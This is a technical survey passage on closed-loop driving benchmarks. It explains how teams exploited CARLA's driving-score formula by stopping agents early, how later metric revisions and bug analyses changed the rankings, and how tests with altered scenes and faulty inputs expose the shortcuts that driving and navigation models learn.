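Nguyen and colleagues ran both Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive on CARLA 0.9.15, and *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports the same version for Bench2Drive. Two newer versions are available. CARLA 0.10 (December 2024) moved to Unreal Engine 5, which renders light and surfaces more realistically, while the later 0.9.16 (September 2025) stayed on Unreal Engine 4.

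Moving a benchmark to the new engine would change the images every agent receives and possibly how the cars handle. Researchers would have to rerun the old agents, and probably retrain them, before comparing them with new ones. Results from 0.9.15 therefore do not carry over to 0.10, even on a route with the same name.

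## The CARLA driving score and how it was gamed

TFv6's driving score falls from 95.2 on Bench2Drive to 3.5 on the Leaderboard's long validation routes. Much of the gap comes from how the score is calculated, though a longer route also gives a car more chances to fail. The score shrinks so quickly with each collision that entrants in CARLA's official competition scored higher by stopping the car after a kilometre or two.

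### The formula in Leaderboards 1.0 and 2.0

An infraction is a collision or a traffic violation. For each route, the driving score multiplies route completion, the percentage of the route that the car covers, by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. The final score is the average over all routes:

$$\text{Driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad P_i=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

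R_i is the completion of route i, and P_i is its penalty. Each type of infraction j has a factor p_j, and n_ij is how many times the car committed it on route i. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists five types. CARLA kept their factors in version 2.0 and added three more types.

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 | Factor in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
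| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | – | 0.70 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a scenario | – | 0.70 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | – | down to 0.70 |

Suppose a car covers 80% of a route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light. Its score is 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. The collision factor is the same at any speed, and an infraction counts the same anywhere on the route. Driving off the road has no factor, but the stretch driven there earns no points.

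CARLA multiplies completion by penalty for each route before averaging across routes, so the final score usually differs from average completion times average penalty. If a car finishes one route without a fault and covers half of another with a penalty of 0.30, its score is (100 + 15) / 2 = 57.5. Multiplying the two averages would give 75 × 0.65 = 48.8.

Unlike SPL, the driving score gives credit for an unfinished route. The simulator ends a route if the car strays more than 30 m from it, does nothing for 180 seconds or runs out of time. The car then keeps the score it has, with no further penalty for failing to arrive.

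### Why it paid to stop

On a 10 km route, a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 if it stops after 1 km and 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if it stops after 2 km, which is the best it can do. If it drives the whole route, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6. Each kilometre adds ten points for route completion, but each collision cuts the whole score by 40%, including the points from earlier kilometres.

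Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked this out for any route length and any mix of infractions. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the fraction of it that the car drives. Let I be the average factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre, so that I is 0.6 for the car above. The expected score is then approximately

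$$S(x)\approx 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

To find the best stopping point, set the slope of this curve to zero:

$$\frac{dS}{dx}=100\,I^{\,xL}\,(1+xL\ln I)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

The team estimated I = 0.43 for its own agent, a version of TransFuser++, from its infractions on the validation routes. This is equivalent to about 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre. For the official test routes, which average 10.3 km, the formula gives x = 0.115, so the agent should stop after 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Its expected score is 4.2 if it stops there and about 0.02 if it drives to the end.

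The best stopping distance in kilometres, −1/ln I, does not depend on the length of the route. Stopping there raises the score if the route is longer than that distance. For 10.3 km routes, this means any I below 0.907, equivalent to hitting more than about two vehicles over the whole route. The flaw therefore hardly matters on short routes. *SimLingo* (2025), which introduces a camera-based driving model, notes that the trade-off does not arise on Bench2Drive.

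The derivation assumes that infractions grow in proportion to distance. Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, points out that this isn't strictly true, because infractions come in whole numbers and some stretches of a route are more dangerous than others.

### Early stopping in practice

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the idea by running the same agent on the 20 validation routes with and without a rule that stopped it after about 1 km. Each figure is the mean of three evaluations.

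| Agent | Route completion (%) | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns, keeps driving | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town kept out of training, keeps driving | 50.2 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town kept out of training, stops early | 10.9 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping raised the first agent's score, as predicted. The increase was more than fivefold, although the agent drove no better. The score without stopping is well above the formula's estimate, probably because a few routes with unusually few infractions account for most of the average.

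For the official competition, the team stopped its car after 1.5 km because early results suggested that the hidden test routes had fewer dangers than the validation routes. The agent measured its distance with the speed sensor and set its target speed to zero at the limit. The simulator ended the route 180 seconds later. The rules on slow driving did not prevent this, since CARLA checks the car's speed only each time it completes a quarter of the route.

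*CarLLaVA* (2024), the paper on the agent that won the 2024 competition, describes using the same tactic. The agent also waits until its steering is almost straight before stopping, so that it doesn't halt in the middle of a junction, where other cars could hit it. None of the good entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list covered more than 18.1% of the route on average. They conclude that all of these entries stopped early, deliberately or in effect. Low completion alone doesn't prove that a stop was deliberate, because the car could have got stuck.

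The choice of stopping distance had a large effect on official scores. In *SimLingo*'s tests, its base model scored 3.9 with a limit of 1,300 m, 4.5 with 1,800 m, 6.9 with 2,100 m and 6.4 with 2,400 m. To measure chance variation, *SimLingo* also reports three submissions at each of the two longest limits. The model scored 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3 with 2,100 m (an average of 5.9) and 6.4, 6.3 and 4.8 with 2,400 m (an average of 5.8). The apparent advantage of 2,100 m was therefore luck, while the two shorter limits were probably worse.

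That variation is large compared with the differences between entrants. On the track without a map, CarLLaVA scored 6.9 and Zimmerlin's team 5.2, a gap of 1.7 points, while one unchanged model's score varied by 1.6. Zimmerlin and colleagues also saw the scores of identical agents differ by more than a point, and some routes were missing from their official results because of technical problems. Few teams could repeat their runs. The test server closed in June 2024, according to *SimLingo*, and *ETA* (2025) reports that it was still closed that December.

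### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed counting infractions per kilometre instead of in total. In their normalised driving score, each exponent in the penalty is divided by d, the distance travelled in kilometres:

$$\widehat{\text{DS}} = R\cdot\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, the product stays at I however far it drives. The score is then about 100·x·I, which rises in a straight line until the end of the route.

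Zimmerlin reports both scores for one agent on the validation routes. With the original formula, the agent scored 0.70 when it kept driving and 4.81 when it stopped after 1 km. With the normalised score, it scored 5.02 when it kept driving and 0.98 when it stopped. These figures use penalty factors a fifth of the original size, 0.10 for a pedestrian and 0.12 for a vehicle, to keep the results in a similar range to before. Scores with and without this scaling are not comparable. The distance-adjusted results that Nguyen and colleagues report for TFv6 and PDM-Lite are normalised driving scores.

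The disadvantage is that each accident lowers the score less on a longer route. With the original factor of 0.50, a car that finishes a 10 km route after hitting one pedestrian scores 100 × 0.5^(1/10) = 93. With the reduced factor of 0.10, it scores 79, still higher than the 50 under the original formula.

### Version 2.1

In March 2025, CARLA's organisers replaced the penalty in the driving score formula. According to the CARLA Leaderboard announcement, participants had found that the way to get a high score was to end the run after a certain percentage of the route instead of trying to complete it. The organisers considered this "against the spirit of the leaderboard", since the aim had become "to find out the best possible moment to stop".

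The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new one:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_{ij}}$$

Each type of infraction now has a coefficient c_j, which is larger for more serious infractions. The penalties are added in the denominator instead of multiplied together. The organisers describe this as changing an exponential score into a linear one, although the resulting curve is not a straight line. The car that covered 80% of its route, hit a vehicle and ran a red light now scores 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1 instead of 33.6.

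The organisers chose coefficients that leave the penalty for a first infraction almost unchanged. The penalties calculated from the two formulas differ mainly when infractions accumulate.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty after one, 2.0 | Penalty after one, 2.1 | Penalty after five, 2.0 | Penalty after five, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
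| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and taking too long to complete a scenario each have a coefficient of 0.40, and slow driving has a coefficient of up to 0.40.

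At a constant infraction rate, stopping no longer pays. Let c be the sum of the coefficients that the car collects per kilometre. After d kilometres of a route of length L, the score and its slope are

$$S(d)=\frac{100\,d/L}{1+cd} \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dd}=\frac{100}{L\,(1+cd)^2}$$

The slope is positive for every d, so driving further always raises the score. For the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route, c is 0.70.

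| Distance driven | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Continuing to drive also adds little to the score. In this example, the second half of the route adds 1.4 points, and the score could never exceed 100/(cL) = 14.3 however far the car drove at that infraction rate.

### What the new formula still rewards

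The following cases come from the formula, not from tests. They involve cars that commit infractions at an uneven rate or commit a great many.

The first is that a bad record now lowers the score less. A car that hits five pedestrians and finishes the route has a penalty multiplier of 0.17, so it scores 16.7. Under version 2.0 it scored 3.1. A car that covers 15% of the route without a fault and then gets stuck scores 15 in both versions, so it used to rank well above the first car and now ranks just below it. Someone who wants to know which agent can complete a drive may agree with the new order, but few passengers or pedestrians would.

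Stopping near the end of a route can also still raise the expected score. A car that stops cleanly at 90% scores 90, while one that hits a pedestrian in the last tenth and finishes scores 50. This is true in both versions, because the first pedestrian collision halves the score in each. If the car can estimate the danger ahead, it does better to stop whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last tenth is above 20%, since its expected score for driving on is then below 90. A car that stops to avoid a likely accident gets the same score as one that has given up at the same point.

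This incentive weakens as a car accumulates infractions. After five pedestrian collisions, a car that stops at 90% of the route scores 15.0, and one that finishes the route but has a sixth collision scores 14.3. After ten, finishing with an eleventh collision scores higher than stopping at 90%, 8.3 against 8.2.

The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* and Bench2Drive both still multiply penalties, as the formula did before the revision. The *RAI Leaderboard*, an offshoot that tests robustness to disturbances such as bad weather or camera noise, ranks agents on their worst score for each kind of disturbance.

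### Bench2Drive's success rate and its two protocols

Bench2Drive's success rate counts only routes finished in time and without an infraction, so it can differ from the driving score, which gives partial credit. A car that finished every route but ran one red light on each would have a driving score of 70 and a success rate of 0%.

Two protocols calculate the driving score differently on the same 220 routes. The CARLA protocol penalizes slow driving, while the Bench2Drive protocol drops that penalty, allows more time for each route, and reports speed separately as "efficiency". *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* describes efficiency as the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic, averaged over 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. A value of 100 means the car keeps pace with the traffic. *SimLingo* explains that efficiency is measured because Leaderboard 1.0 did not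 penalize slow driving, so most models crept along, which makes it much easier to react to other road users.

*Hydra-NeXt* (2025) reports several models under both protocols. Its own model scores 65.89 with the CARLA protocol and 73.86 with the Bench2Drive protocol.

| Model | Efficiency | Driving score, CARLA protocol | Driving score, Bench2Drive protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 198 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 8.0 |
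| Hydra-MDP | 187 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 7.2 |
| VAD | 158 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 2.9 |
| UniAD | 129 | 37.7 | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| TCP-traj | 77 | 36.8 | 59.9 | 23.1 |
| DriveAdapter | 70 | 42.9 | 64.2 | 21.3 |
| ThinkTwice | 69 | 39.9 | 62.4 | 22.6 |

Models that drive slower than the traffic gain 21 to 23 points from the change of protocol, while faster ones gain 3 to 8, and this changes the ranking. ThinkTwice is 13 points behind Hydra-MDP under the CARLA protocol and 2.5 points ahead under the other protocol. VAD and UniAD also swap places. The table can't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the speed penalty and how much from the extra time.

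Most recent papers use the Bench2Drive protocol, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Papers do not always make clear which protocol they mean. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists slow driving among the Bench2Drive penalties, with a factor of 0.70. Wang and colleagues include SafeDrive's score of 66.8 in a table of Bench2Drive results but attribute its low rank partly to penalties for slow driving, which that protocol leaves out. If the penalties did count, SafeDrive's score isn't comparable with the others in the table.

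Repeated runs vary less on Bench2Drive than on the official routes, but still enough to affect close comparisons. *SimLingo* reports a driving score of 85.1 (standard deviation 0.95) and a success rate of 67.3% (standard deviation 2.1 points). Having the model describe its reasoning before acting raised its driving score by 0.7, a gain the paper does not treat as significant. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran published models for *Comfortably Stuck*, SimLingo scored 87.7 and SparseDriveV2 scored 87.2, although SparseDriveV2's published score was about four points higher than SimLingo's.

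### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive also scores comfort, meaning how smoothly a car drives. It adapts a check from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recordings of human driving. The check sets limits on six quantities, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how quickly the car turns). In nuPlan, a single violation during a short drive fails the whole drive. Since a longer route would almost always fail such a test, Jia and colleagues split each route into one-second segments. A segment is comfortable if every frame stays within all the limits, and a route's comfort score is the share of comfortable segments.

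Aghajanzadeh and colleagues showed in *Comfortably Stuck* that the comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still. They reran eight models on all 220 routes and logged the cars' motion. Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated with the share of time spent stationary at r = 0.97.

| Model | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
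| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

For most models, the original comfort score is close to the percentage of time the car is stationary. VAD and UniAD, the two worst-driving models, get the highest comfort scores because they get stuck most often.

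Part of the cause is programming errors that make almost any moving car fail. The software compares turning speeds in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the limits about 57 times too strict. nuPlan's limit on yaw rate is 0.95 radians per second, or 54 degrees. If 0.95 is read as degrees, a right-angle turn has to take about a minute and a half. The software also assumes 10 measurements per second when CARLA records 20, smooths the signals over too short a time, and compares turning speed with a limit meant for its rate of change. It processes each one-second segment separately, which creates artificial jolts at the edges.

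Fixing these errors lowered the correlation with stationary time only to 0.66, because a stationary car still collects a comfortable segment every second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore also defined segments by distance instead of time, dividing each route into 100 pieces of equal length and counting a piece as comfortable if the car stays within the limits throughout. A stationary car reaches no new pieces and so gains nothing, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Using fewer, longer pieces changed the scores considerably but left the ranking the same.

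The correction moves Orion from seventh to first in comfort and SimLingo from third to last. It also weakens the apparent conflict between driving well and driving smoothly. The correlation between driving score and comfort was −0.73 with the original measure. With the corrected one it is −0.42, which could be chance with only eight models, and it disappears after controlling for speed. Faster driving does appear to be less comfortable. The new measure was designed to remove the link between comfort and stationary time, so the absence of that link confirms that the correction works as designed but not that passengers would agree with its scores.

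### When the benchmark does the steering

The same study found a fault in Bench2Drive's default controller that affects the driving score. Many models output a planned path, which the controller turns into steering. It calculates one steering angle from this path and another towards the next target point on the route, and uses the second if it is smaller or if the car is far off its path. The rule is meant to reduce jitter on straight roads, but in some scenarios it overrode the model in more than half of all frames.

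Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the rule off for the two of their eight models that use this controller, and tested them on ten routes. VAD's driving score barely changed (52.4 to 52.5), but UniAD's fell from 53.4 to 19.8, so its default score had depended heavily on the controller's rule. On the same routes, a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target points scored 48.6, within five points of both models' default scores.

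The target points were also farther ahead of the car than in training, where the typical distance was 5 m. In Bench2Drive's tests it was typically 65 m for UniAD and 17 m for VAD. Moving the points closer to their training distance raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. Those scores come from only ten routes, but VAD also led on the full set of 220, scoring 46.2 to UniAD's 37.6 with both corrections. Under the default settings, *Hydra-NeXt* had reported UniAD ahead, 45.8 to 42.4.

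## What happens to scores when the test scene changes

An agent can score well on familiar scenes because it has learned to drive or navigate in general, or because it has learned details of those scenes. To find out which, several research groups have kept the place and the task the same, changed one thing in the scene, and measured how far the score fell. Moving an agent from Gibson's buildings to Matterport3D's is a less precise test because it changes the layout, image quality and route lengths at once.

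Most of these studies report the fall as a percentage of the starting score, which means little unless the starting score is also given. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% has lost 20 percentage points, or 25% of its starting score. An agent that falls from 20% to 15% has also lost 25%, although it rarely succeeded even before the scene changed.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, all in Town 13 and averaging 219 m. The two routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. One has a standard CARLA scenario or none, and the other has one of 17 new kinds of scene. In these scenes, for example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, a parked car stands at an odd angle, or stickers cover part of a stop sign. The rules forbid training on the new scenes.

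The team tested seven learned models and a scripted expert, a version of PDM-Lite they had extended to handle the new scenes. As in Bench2Drive, success means finishing a route without an infraction.

| Model | Success, familiar routes (%) | Success, altered routes (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0 |
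| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 (true positions) | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8 |
| Scripted expert (true positions) | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

On average, the seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate, which fell from 63% to 48%. Their driving scores fell by only about 9%, because a car that hits something and then finishes the route still earns partial credit.

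PlanT 2.0, the best learned model on familiar routes, led TransFuser++ by 6.5 points on those routes but trailed it by 3.1 points on altered ones.

Newer agents score higher than older ones on both familiar and altered routes, but their scores drop by a similar percentage on the altered ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a success rate for TFv6 of 93.3% on familiar routes and 70.7% on altered ones, a relative drop of 24%. BridgeDrive, another recent agent that uses cameras and lidar, fell from 95.0% to 75.0%, a relative drop of 21%.

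### Blocked roads and printed walls

How far scores fall depends on what the new scene requires. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate for the four models that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). This combined score fell by about 4% on average when the car only had to ignore the new element, such as a construction site beside the road. It fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something unfamiliar and by 34% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar. It fell most, by 54%, in scenes that called for behaviour that the training data rarely or never showed.

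In one of those scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. TransFuser++ lost 27% of its combined score. In one recorded case, it correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 lost 70%, although it receives the true positions of objects as input.

In another scene, a wall stands across the road, and in four of its five versions the wall carries a large photograph of a road. Each of the four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0. SimLingo, which has only a camera, planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although it has lidar, which measures distance and should show the wall as a solid surface despite the photograph. It also failed to mark other unfamiliar obstacles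 as objects, although they showed up clearly in the lidar data.

PlanT 2.0's collision with the wall is weaker evidence. Its input included static objects only if they belonged to construction sites, so it may never have received the wall's position.

The pairing is also less exact for these scenes than for the others. An obscured stop sign is paired with the same sign uncovered, but the blocked road and the wall are each paired with an empty road. The fall in score therefore reflects both the difficulty of stopping and waiting and the unfamiliarity of the scene. The scripted expert lost almost nothing on the altered routes overall, so the difficulty probably accounts for little of the fall, at least for a driver that knows where everything is.

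### How a planner learns to watch the cones

*PlanT 2.0* suggests how a planner can receive an obstacle's position and still drive into it. The planner's input is a list of objects, so researchers can move or delete one and see how the planned path changes. In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a warning sign stands in the car's lane with traffic cones behind it. When the researchers moved the whole site into the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's lane, the planned path still swerved. When they left the sign in the lane but removed the cones, the path went straight into the sign.

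These tests checked only the planned path in single altered scenes, but Fail2Drive later confirmed the result with the car driving. Removing the cones cut PlanT 2.0's combined score on those routes from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended instead on the main warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed. SimLingo lost about a quarter of its score.

Uniform training data can teach a driving model to react to the wrong cue. A model trained by imitation learns whatever cue best predicts the expert's action. If every construction site in the recordings has the same parts in the same arrangement and blocks the car's lane, then "swerve when there are cones" fits the recordings just as well as "swerve when something is in the way". Training therefore doesn't favor the second rule, and the difference shows only when someone moves the cones.

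A planner can also learn the expert's habits as cues. PDM-Lite, the expert, pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in its recordings a car that has turned outwards always has a clear road. The team rotated the car by hand in four scenarios while oncoming traffic still blocked the way. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned 10 to 15 degrees. PDM-Lite also changes lanes along nearly the same curve each time. When the team placed the car closer to the obstacle, the planner kept to that curve and would have hit the obstacle. The recordings contain no crashes, and the planner often kept accelerating after a collision.

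*PlanT 2.0* recommends more varied obstacles and less predictable experts. Some of these faults may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to PDM-Lite. But many CARLA agents learn from PDM-Lite recordings, so agents that use cameras are likely to learn similar shortcuts.

### Leaving a town out of training

The same paper also reports scores in a new town with the same kinds of scenario. On CARLA's official validation routes, which are in Town 13, a version of PlanT 2.0 trained partly in that town had a normalised (per-kilometre) driving score of 28.6, while a version never trained there scored 13.4. Each figure has a standard deviation of 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Route completion fell much less, from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the loss came from additional infractions. In the same comparison, the normalised score of TransFuser++ fell from 4.94 to 2.12.

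Memorised streets may not explain all of the drop of more than half. Almost 40% of the original training data came from Town 13, and the team replaced it by repeating data from the other towns. The second planner therefore trained on less varied data and was also tested in an unfamiliar town. Using new recordings from other towns instead of repeated data would separate the two effects.

### Closing the gap

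Some groups have reduced the drop in scores on Fail2Drive by training the agent further or by adding other programs around it. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive on CARLA's standard training routes and had a scripted expert take over when it failed or was about to fail. They then trained it on the expert's corrections. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes rose from 55% to 63%, although it had trained on none of the new scenes.

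*AutoAgent0* leaves the driving model unchanged. A separate detector and a set of rules check each planned path, and if every path fails, a vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as steering around the obstacle or reversing. This raised the success rate of the camera-based agent SparseDriveV2 on altered routes from 52.7% to 81.0%, and cut the relative drop in success between the original and altered routes from 29% to 5%. The team trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark, so part of the gain may come from better detection of the kinds of object it contains.

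ROSE-Drive also narrowed the gap. Before Huang and colleagues made any changes for Fail2Drive, ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%, averaged over familiar and altered routes. After they revised it using 68 of the 200 routes, its success rate on the other 132 was 94.7%, compared with 68.9% for AutoMoT alone. The kinds of scene were probably no longer new to the system after the revision, so the first result is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

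### Finding the width at which a car should stop

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) changes one measurement in small steps to show how much change an agent tolerates, which a paired test cannot show because it compares only two scenes. In one of the paper's CARLA tests, a car 1.84 m wide has to pass between two parked cars, and the gap narrows from 3.64 m to zero over 12 steps. The paper counts a gap below 2.30 m as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin.

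The study then separates two probabilities that the driving score combines. Commitment is the probability that the car tries to get through a gap, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. A curve fitted to the results for each one gives the width at which that probability crosses one half. An agent with good judgement would have nearly the same width for both, because it would stop trying when the gap became too narrow to pass.

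| Agent | Tries in half of runs at (m) | Passes cleanly in half of runs at (m) | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score on blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 3.14 | 3.14 | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 | 2.79 | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 | 2.51 | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | tries at every width | 2.90 | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | tries at every width | 3.38 | 0 | 52.2 |

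SimLingo never stopped, even when the two parked cars closed the road, and it had the highest driving score on the blocked widths. A car that stops earns points only for the road up to the obstacle, whereas one that pushes past can finish the route with a collision penalty. Pushing through doesn't always lead to a high score, since BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 m and scored lowest.

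To summarise the results, the team proposes a measure called decision accuracy:

$$\text{Decision accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{clean passes}}{\text{passable runs}}+\frac{\text{stops}}{\text{blocked runs}}\right)$$

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes can score at most 0.5. The expert averaged 0.74 over the parked-car test and two tests that require a left turn across oncoming traffic, while TFv6 averaged 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. BridgeDrive's average driving score on the same tests was 71.8, above SimLingo's 63.0 and TransFuser++'s 59.5.

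Agents that stopped for a parked car usually did not wait for moving ones. Each agent had 29 runs in which the gaps between oncoming cars were too short to cross safely. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in six and BridgeDrive in three. The other learned agents never waited.

The narrowest gap an agent can pass through also depends on the objects around it. SimLingo needed a wider gap than any other agent between two parked cars, but between a vending machine and street barriers it passed cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 m, narrower than any other agent managed. TFv6 would not drive past a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into its lane.

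The widths are approximate because the team ran each agent only three times at each gap, and CARLA's results vary between identical runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran the same setup five times, some runs scored 53.7 and others 32.2. Changing the safety margins also reordered the agents in the middle of the ranking, though the expert and TFv6 stayed at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom.

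The team applied the same method to a warehouse robot in the Isaac Sim simulator, using heavy slabs, pallets or stacked cartons to narrow an aisle from 2.5 m until it closed. The robot's trained navigation model, X-Mobility, passed cleanly in 40 of the 115 runs where the gap was wide enough. When the gap was blocked, it stopped only in front of cartons. It did so in all 15 of those runs, but it also did not enter most of the carton gaps that were wide enough. The next aisle was always open, but the model never took it.

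Further training made the robot better at passing through gaps but worse at judging whether they were passable. Bulat and colleagues retrained the whole model on demonstrations with the slabs and pallets and kept the cartons for testing. In all three settings, the new version passed every passable gap cleanly but never stopped at a blocked one. Its decision accuracy still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so that average alone would have suggested progress, and a developer who measured only clean passes would have seen a perfect result.

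### Faulty cameras and reworded instructions

Indoor studies can change what the agent receives and leave the building alone. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, tested seven agents in Habitat's scanned buildings, four on ObjectGoal and three on instruction following. They added faults to the colour images (such as blur, poor light or blacked-out frames), to the depth images (such as random noise or missing readings) and to the instructions (such as a change of tone, hidden words or misleading phrases). Their performance retention score is the average share of its normal performance that an agent keeps:

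$$\text{PRS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}$$

Here m_0 is the agent's success rate or SPL with clean inputs, m_k is the same measure with fault k, and K is the number of faults.

VLFM, the ObjectGoal system that explores the edges of its map, kept 94% of its success rate on average when the colour images were faulty. The instruction followers NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which use only a colour camera, kept 62% and 64% of theirs on one of the two instruction sets. But random noise in the depth image cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0, which fits its earlier collapse on HM3D with estimated depth. WMNav, which also receives depth images but chooses where to go mainly from colour, fell only from 55% to 49%.

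An average over faults can hide such a collapse. L3MVN, another ObjectGoal system, succeeded in 50% of episodes with clean inputs. It succeeded in only 2% with random noise, and in 25%, 34% and 51% with the other three depth faults, which gives an average retention score of about 0.56. Jiang and colleagues also note that the score is not very informative for agents that perform poorly to begin with. They used one main strength of fault for each test set, so the results don't show how much noise an agent can take before it fails, as a gradual test would.

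Rewording an instruction could lower success rates as much as a bad image. Capitalising important words changed success rates by only 1% or 2%, but rewriting the instructions in a professional or formal style cut ETPNav's by 37% to 40% and NaVid's by 22% to 26%. The researchers think ETPNav's drop was probably larger because its language component is smaller and learned from a narrow range of instructions.

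Several of these losses could be reduced. ETPNav kept 62% of its success rate under depth faults, and 89% after small network layers trained on faulty depth images were added. The same technique did badly with colour images, for which training on deliberately damaged images worked much better. Using a language model to rewrite each instruction into a standard form raised the share of success kept by 14 to 32 percentage points, depending on the agent.

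### Whether rare scenes should count

The scripted expert, a privileged driver that Fail2Drive extended specifically for these scenes, reached 95.3% on the altered routes. This shows that a safe way through exists, but not that a car could find it with a camera.

A scripted expert's failure does not prove that a scene is impassable. In one test by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine sticks out into the lane but always leaves at least 2.32 m free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20. A benchmark that relied on the expert to decide which scenes are passable would have labelled this one impassable. Bulat and colleagues therefore measure the gap to determine whether a scene is passable.

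A second objection is that scenes like these are too rare to matter, which is nearly true for average performance. If one situation in a thousand were altered, SimLingo's success rate would fall from 79.3% to 79.28%. An agent that still fails one familiar route in five would gain more from improving at ordinary driving.

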